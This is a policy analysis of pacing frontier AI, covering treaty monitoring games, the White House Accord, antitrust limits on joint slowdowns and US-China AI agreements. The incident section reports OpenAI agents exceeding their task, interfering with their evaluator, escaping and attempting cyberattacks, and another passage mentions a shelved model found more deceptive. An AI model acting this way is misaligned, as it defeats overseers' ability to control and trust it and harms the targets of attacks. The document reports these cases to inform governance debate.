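| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and cooperation becomes worth less than that at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

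Deterrence in this sense offers limited protection. On average, a country would lose more than it gained by cheating, but one that tried anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. To lower that rate, governments would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

The agreement would last longer if both countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify it, because cooperation would then be less risky and so more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. With the same proportional cut in the game, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

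Slower responses and faster growth in compute also shorten cooperation. It lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need much cheaper inspections than in Gan's main example, or much slower growth in compute.

Gan assumes that the cheater can use its full research programme, including all the chips it has added since the pause began. That seems too pessimistic for a treaty under which inspectors monitor the declared data centres, because a cheater would have to rely on hidden chips. If its hidden compute did not grow, the window would not shrink in this way. The draft treaty's controls on chip production could therefore slow or stop the shrinking, as long as inspectors could find most of the chips.

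### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A clear leader has time to respond because the follower must first close the gap, and copying helps the follower less as the gap narrows. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down in this way. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it can close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in Gan's main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

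When countries are exactly level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a lead becomes decisive only when it equals the progress a country would make in the first 12 months at full speed, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If the first six months' progress is enough for a decisive lead, cooperation never starts.

Cooperation also depends on what each side expects from an open race. In the main example, each country would get half the control over the outcome. If the leader would instead get 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from avoiding disaster and more to gain from cheating, and the last date for cooperation falls to month 10.8. The leader might therefore have to offer the follower something extra, as in Fearon's remedy.

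A narrower gap between the United States and China may make China more willing to accept equal terms, but in Gan's model it also leaves both countries less time to catch a violation. Export controls that slow China's research would give both countries more time to respond, but would also make China less inclined to sign.

### How a slowdown at home can raise global risk

Gan also studies what happens if the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing. Some domestic rules then make a catastrophe more likely.

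One such rule slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling. If nobody else is developing AI, it cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower is racing, it raises the global chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. Another rule, which makes researchers work with an older model, cuts the leader's own risk from 75 to 68 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent.

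Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up with models that are just as powerful and, Gan assumes, less safe. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the rule about older models, although it would apply only after a company had trained a much stronger model. Gan's result is a reason to test how that proposal would work against a rival that keeps racing before writing it into law.

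Slowing down more evenly works better. If the leader spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research throughout, 25 percent on safety and the rest on serving customers, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with all its research compute moved to safety, lowers it to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can continue without the leader losing its lead. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 7 percent.

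These improvements depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. That might happen if the country could then protect everyone else. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower completes the transition too, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with the leader's 12-month pause and 79 percent, instead of 7, with the 24-month mutual pause. Equal safety research by the follower would help a great deal in that case, which is another reason to include it in a treaty.

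### How far to trust the results

Gan's dates describe a scenario and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan assumes the cost of monitoring and chooses, without evidence to guide the choice, the values that the two countries put on survival and strategic control.

The dates when cooperation works depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe, and a higher risk does not always make a deal easier. In the game, governments think a mutual race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but in the AI scenario the figure is 80 percent. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation would work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were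 28 percent, the countries would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 0.1.

Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is enough to win a decisive advantage. In the calculations behind the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But the leader restarts with more compute and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating, and the clock makes cheating look more tempting than it is, at least for a follower this far behind.

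Gan's game has only two players, and each country acts as a single decision-maker. Real governments face elections and lobbying, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, and a third country could advance while the two leaders watched each other. Gan also covers only one round of decisions at a time. He suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. False alarms could make it harder, as could countries changing their investment in compute in response to the pause.

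In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible. A country that expects its rival to race does best to race too, however good the inspectors are. Fearon thinks two states would have little trouble escaping a pure assurance game, because they could talk to each other. But Gan's countries begin in a prisoner's dilemma, which monitoring turns into an assurance game only while the response window stays open.

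## Whether companies can bind themselves

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that two selfish companies could sometimes slow down together without any law. Real companies have made safety promises since at least 2018. The most official came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord, the closest thing yet to an agreement between frontier developers and a state.

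### The White House Accord

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (now part of his company SpaceX) and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

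Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
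2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They committed to these measures whether or not the law requires them. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, but none of them promised to support doing so.

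Trump told reporters that the accord was "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also called it "morally binding". In practice, a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which can be expensive for a company that wants government contracts or export permits. But Trump wants American companies to move fast, so he is unlikely to punish one for moving too fast.

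The accord sets no limit on speed or capability, so a company could double its pace of training and still comply if its four layers were in place. There is no penalty for breaking the accord, and no other government is a party. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. These views are compatible, because an internal audit team is worth having even if nobody can force a company to listen to it.

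The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House says the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

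The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. The first deadline has not arrived, so no signatory can have missed one yet. Admitting embedded evaluators is the most demanding step any signatory has taken, but it is hard to credit the accord for it because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to do so before they signed.

### How earlier promises fared

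In its *Charter* (2018), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company worried that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for safety. The *Charter* gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI has so far kept competing with everyone. That does not prove it has broken its word, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. The clause would also take effect when the prize was nearest and OpenAI had the most to lose by giving up. This makes its promise hard to believe, for the same reason that the promises of Fearon's rising state are.

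In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

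*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

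A company with a low score may have kept its promise without saying so, and there are good reasons to keep quiet about security. Still, outsiders cannot rely on a promise if they cannot tell whether the company is keeping it. A high score is not very reassuring either, since OpenAI had the highest score a year before its agents attacked other companies.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further on paper by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This was close to a conditional promise to stop. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, so the promise covered companies in both the US and China.

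But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. By the February 2025 deadline, xAI had produced only a draft, which covered only models it had not yet started to develop. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it weeks later. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied breaking them.

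The companies have also rewritten their own policies as competition has increased:

| Company | Change |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Its stricter security standard no longer covers theft by some sophisticated insiders, a change made shortly before it released a model under that standard |
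| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause alone |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, implied that the company would pause training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. OpenAI attached conditions to its exception, including that it would first check that any relaxation did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the relaxation publicly.

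These revisions have some justification. Companies wrote the early policies before they knew much about the models they would build, and a promise to match rivals is more honest than an unconditional promise that nobody intends to keep. But if three companies each make their safeguards depend on those of the other two, one careless release can allow all three to relax their safeguards.

### What pulls against a promise

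The obvious pressure on companies comes from investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors paying that price expect enormous growth. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

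Anthropic's new shareholders cannot simply vote to develop AI faster, though. Under the share structure that Fortune described in October, a trust whose members may not directly own the company's stock elects most of the board, and the seven founders control just over half the votes on almost everything else. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits and hold back a model even if that loses money.

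The pressure comes through the share price instead. A fall makes raising money for chips more expensive and employees who hold shares poorer. OpenAI has put off its listing, but on the day of the accord it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

Customers want more capable models, and often more independent ones. While Brockman was at the White House promising controls, OpenAI was in San Francisco presenting products designed to make AI more persistent and autonomous. If a developer delays a release, business customers can often buy from a competitor. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead to stick to its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but a company that delayed releases would probably have lost some sales.

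Employees can refuse jobs at careless companies, as Amodei hopes, and more than a thousand signed the July letter about pacing. But many own shares that would lose value in a long delay, and those who see a danger may not have the power to stop it. OpenAI's executives ignored employees' warnings before the July hack, and company emails show that they asked for faster testing, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord would "empower an internal team" to check the controls, but the published layers do not give that team the right to block a release.

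AI companies face some legal and public pressure to be cautious. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the July hack, and Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 55 percent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. But the companies also have allies in the government that is supposed to enforce their commitments. The Straits Times also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

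### When companies have held back

Even so, companies sometimes give up a release they could have sold. The day before the accord, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

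This is evidence that an internal standard can override a commercial schedule. OpenAI was seeking funding at the time, and announcing a success would have helped. But nobody outside the company could have forced it to hold the model back, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was probably a matter of weeks. Shelving a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one, though OpenAI did pause its largest training work that month.

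An older case shows how competition can end restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This reasoning made sense, since a model does less to speed up a race when others already have something similar, but it also meant that Anthropic's restraint lasted only until its rivals caught up.

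One company can delay a product for weeks or months, especially if it has found a specific fault. To slow down for a year or more, it would need its rivals to slow down too, and the law makes that difficult to arrange.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone breaks no competition law. If it agrees with its rivals to do so, it may, and American law reaches that result as follows:

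1. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate businesses that restrain trade. Two companies that independently make the same decision are safe, but a court can infer an agreement from their meetings, messages and behaviour.
2. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals automatically, including price fixing and straightforward limits on output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to competition.
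3. A pact to delay better models or cap training would limit what rivals offer their customers. A court might condemn it automatically, or it might apply the rule of reason because the arrangement is so unusual.
4. Under the rule of reason, the companies would need to show more than that the pact made people safer. They would have to explain how it helped competition.

The last step follows from *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought competition harmful in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. AI companies would be making much the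 same argument if they defended an agreement to stop racing on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

Governments have also treated agreements to hold back technology as illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled and promised not to restrain its development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would say that their delay protects the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it, but they too would be rivals agreeing on how quickly to improve a product.

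No court has ruled on an agreement between companies to limit the pace of AI development. The companies could argue that customers buy more of a technology they trust, so a common safety standard enlarges the market. This argument might work for a modest standard but seems much weaker for a year's delay. The possible antitrust penalties make lawyers cautious, since customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

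Different kinds of safety cooperation carry very different risks. This is a rough ranking:

| What rivals do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Low |
| Warn one another about attacks and escaped models, without sharing prices or product plans | Low |
| Agree on common tests, while each company decides what to do about the results | Fairly low |
| Agree not to release any model that fails a common test | Uncertain |
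| Agree on release dates, compute caps or a waiting period | High |
| Refuse to do business with a developer that will not join | High |

The regular meetings promised in the accord belong near the top of this table if the companies discuss only standards, but lower down if anyone starts to discuss when the next model should come out. After the signing, Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Duball quotes this as reassurance about safety, but a lawyer suing the companies might quote it as evidence of collusion.

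*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for the uncertain middle of the table. If tests find dangerous capabilities in one company's model, that company pauses the relevant work and tells the others, which pause similar work. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. In the loosest version, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In stronger versions, they agree in advance to pause, or all hire the same auditor. In the strongest, the law requires them to pause. The versions most likely to hold without a law also look most like an agreement between competitors.

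### What a government could permit or require

Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Only Congress, or officials it has authorised, can grant an exemption.

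The quickest help would be a review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. In 2020 the department told six drug companies that it would not object if they shared information about facilities for making Covid-19 antibody treatments. The companies had promised not to exchange prices. AI companies could ask for a similar letter covering shared tests or even a short joint pause.

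Such a letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case within months, but the investigation supports the argument, mentioned by Leicht and Singer, that a president could use antitrust law against companies that slow down.

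This administration looks less hostile to meetings about safety. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose in 2025 to lead the Federal Trade Commission (the other federal antitrust agency), is a vice chair of the task force that met the companies in December. His involvement makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings unlikely. Companies could rely on it much less if they used the meetings to agree on a slowdown, which the president opposes.

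Congress could offer firmer protection by passing an antitrust exemption, as it has before in limited ways. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the damages that companies face for registered joint research, and the Defense Production Act has let companies coordinate under government supervision in emergencies, as they did with medical supplies in 2020. An exemption for AI could allow named companies to agree on a waiting period while an official attended their meetings and made sure they did not discuss prices. The companies might use the exemption to protect themselves from newcomers, and it would not require them to agree on anything.

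A mandate solves both problems. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, as Amodei's principles would allow, the companies would be obeying a law, and there would be no private agreement to challenge. American companies may also lobby for such a law together, even though they might violate antitrust law by carrying out the same slowdown under their own agreement. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that rivals do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for legislation.

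### What domestic law adds

Existing law punishes some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares. But these laws deal with deception, and a company doesn't deceive anyone by announcing that it is dropping a promise, as Anthropic did in February.

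California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company writes its own framework and may weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines, of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover.

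If the law itself set the limit, a company could not release itself from its promise, because changing a statute takes a majority in Congress and normally the president's signature. An official or a judge would decide whether the company had complied. OpenAI's charter, the Seoul frameworks and Anthropic's promise to match its rivals all leave that decision to the company.

The same limit would also apply to every American developer from the same day. A chief executive who wanted to slow down could tell investors that competitors had to wait too, and a customer who disliked the delay would have no faster American company to turn to. This would remove much of each company's excuse for retreating from its own promises. The limit would also cover xAI and any newcomer, whether or not their leaders believe in pacing.

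Enforcement would still take money and expertise. A penalty would have to outweigh the value of being first, or the government would need the power to stop a training run in progress. And whenever Congress considered tightening the limit, American companies could truthfully object that it did not bind their Chinese rivals.

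## Whether the parties agree enough about the danger

A limit that also bound Chinese developers would need Beijing's consent, and the two governments talk about the dangers of AI in very different ways. They could still agree to a limit for different reasons. One might accept it because it fears losing control of AI, and the other because it fears its rival's weapons.

How much the parties must agree about the danger depends on how much the deal requires them to give up. An emergency phone line requires so little that a government can want one even if it thinks a disaster very unlikely. A cap on the most capable models requires states to give up a lot, especially whichever is ahead. A government would accept a cap only if it thought racing extremely dangerous, or if it expected its rival to catch and punish any cheating. In the earlier worked example, fear alone was enough only when a rival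 put the risk of disaster above about 47 percent.

Each side also has to guess what the other believes. In an assurance game, a government that fears AI will still race if it thinks its rival doesn't fear it. Leaders' statements about the danger therefore matter even if they include no commitments.

### How far apart the views are

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through audits, monitoring and other familiar means. All three know the field well, but they disagree about how quickly AI can change the world and how much power intelligence brings. Nobody is likely to settle either point before governments have to decide.

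Most heads of the largest AI companies say that development is going too fast, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, so he wants to slow down rather than stop. Huang, then head of Nvidia, did not want to slow down at all.

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. That should make a limit easier to defend in an election, but people can think this because they worry about jobs or scams, without having considered extinction or what they would give up for a treaty.

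President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, and he had already called fears about AI a hoax, as Stan (2026) recounts in *‘Always under human control’*. On 24 September, hours before he met President Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail, and that China felt the same way.

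Xi sounded different that day, speaking of a "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to boundaries, but Xi did not offer to slow anything down. "Human control" is an easy promise for a government to make, since an AI system that faithfully served the Chinese Communist Party, or an American president, would be under human control. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). That sounds partly like a complaint about American controls on chip exports, which China has long criticised.

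US officials have not taken a single position on the danger. According to the Chinese account of the same meeting, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column in Townhall, reports that in May Treasury Secretary Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks that needed the leaders' attention. Runaway AI is close to what worries Christiano.

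Suspicion may be a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Trump has called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks only because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. People in both capitals suspect that talk of safety is a trick to help the other side, and anyone who believes that will discount even a sincere warning.

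### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence of the danger available to everyone is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and their attacks on outside companies. The incident is partly named after Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, describes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* how the agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. METR published an investigation of the incident in August. Goldstein and Salib count it among several cases in which powerful unreleased models broke out inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

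For years, people who worried about loss of control had argued that a capable system might pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend and might work against attempts to check it. OpenAI's agents did both in the incident. But this doesn't show that such systems will try to take over, or that better security could not contain them. The incident would look like an early warning to someone who agreed with Christiano before July, but like a security failure with an ordinary remedy to someone who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor.

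The incident changed opinions most inside the industry. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Wagman had wondered whether companies' talk of danger also served their competitive interests, and found that suspicion harder to maintain afterwards. Trump called the fears a hoax even after the incident.

The incident may matter for diplomacy because it gave governments an example of a shared danger other than extinction. Suppose an agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid. Officials in Beijing would have to quickly work out whether the American government had ordered the attack. Both governments would want a fast and believable explanation, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

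Two months later, they agreed to set up a way to provide one. The incident probably helped, but it cannot be the only reason, because the two presidents had already agreed in May to start talks on AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recalls. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by 21 July officials were planning talks for September,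 the first on AI under Trump.

Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope that Xi's visit to Washington would produce a deal. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought the visit was unlikely to produce a sweeping agreement to slow AI but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

Both proved right. On 26 September the governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short bulletin from China's state news agency, gives the Chinese wording. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI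 safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on contact between working-level officials could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders would.

Bessent described more ambitious aims on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

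Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention military decisions.

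| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Dialogue | Guard against shared risks, avoid misunderstanding, compare ways of testing models | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Military use | Humans involved in major decisions | No mention after Shenzhen |
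| General safeguards | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Communication and coordination, AI under human control |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement | "Artificial intelligence" |

Bessent may still have been right despite the missing sentence, because official reports of summits are short and selective, and China had already accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons. But an agreement that only one side has reported is unreliable, because the other side can later give a different account of it.

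### What the agreements leave open

Bessent described the military agreement in three ways in the same interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Under the first version, a person would have to take part every time an AI system chose a target. Under the third, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let AI choose every target for the rest of the day. Automatic missile defences, which may have only seconds to react, would probably violate the first version and comply with the third. He also did not say what "involved" means, and a person who approves whatever a machine recommends is involved in a sense.

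The incident channel also has gaps. The announcements do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either government to investigate. Nor do they account for the fact that most incidents will happen inside companies. An American official cannot warn Beijing about an escaped model until the company that lost it tells Washington, and a company facing lawsuits may want to talk to its lawyers first.

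Terminology is also a problem. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. Trump uses the new term to mean AI in general. Under that usage, a promise not to build superintelligence, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would cover all AI, including spam filters.

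Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that "minimum guardrails" would be good, but admitted that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not let strong regulations hold the technology back. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays both remarks, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the meeting mainly as a clash between two approaches.

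None of this amounts to a treaty limiting AI development. Bessent mentioned no signed text, inspections or penalties. The agreements do not limit training compute, model capabilities, releases or recursive self-improvement, and they cover military use only in the vague terms above. They show that two governments with very different public views of AI can agree during a race on measures that require little of them.

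The two presidents are due to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut much of the substance from the summit's own agenda, which made it a convenient setting for them. The business left over from Shenzhen is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce. The presidents could also use the meeting to put the military agreement in writing. They would give up little by doing so, and it would show whether they both mean the same thing by the agreement.

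### The rivalry that continued

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, a gap Amodei had wanted the government to close. Bessent defended both policies in the same interview. He said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

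He has a point about weapons. Neither country has to give up any of its lead to keep a human in charge of a missile launch. But a limit on how fast AI improves would restrict the competition itself, so success with the first kind of agreement is weak evidence that the two countries could reach the second. The trade talks also seem to have kept to less sensitive subjects. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) observed that the new Board of Trade dealt with "non-sensitive goods" and seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". After the September summit, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counted technology competition among the unresolved questions.

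American policy on chips has changed direction several times. In January the government lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers, subject to a 25 percent export tax, but companies had not completed any sales by May, partly because of China's own policy, according to The Washington Times. In November the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence. Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group says the government must choose between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects it to end up somewhere in between.

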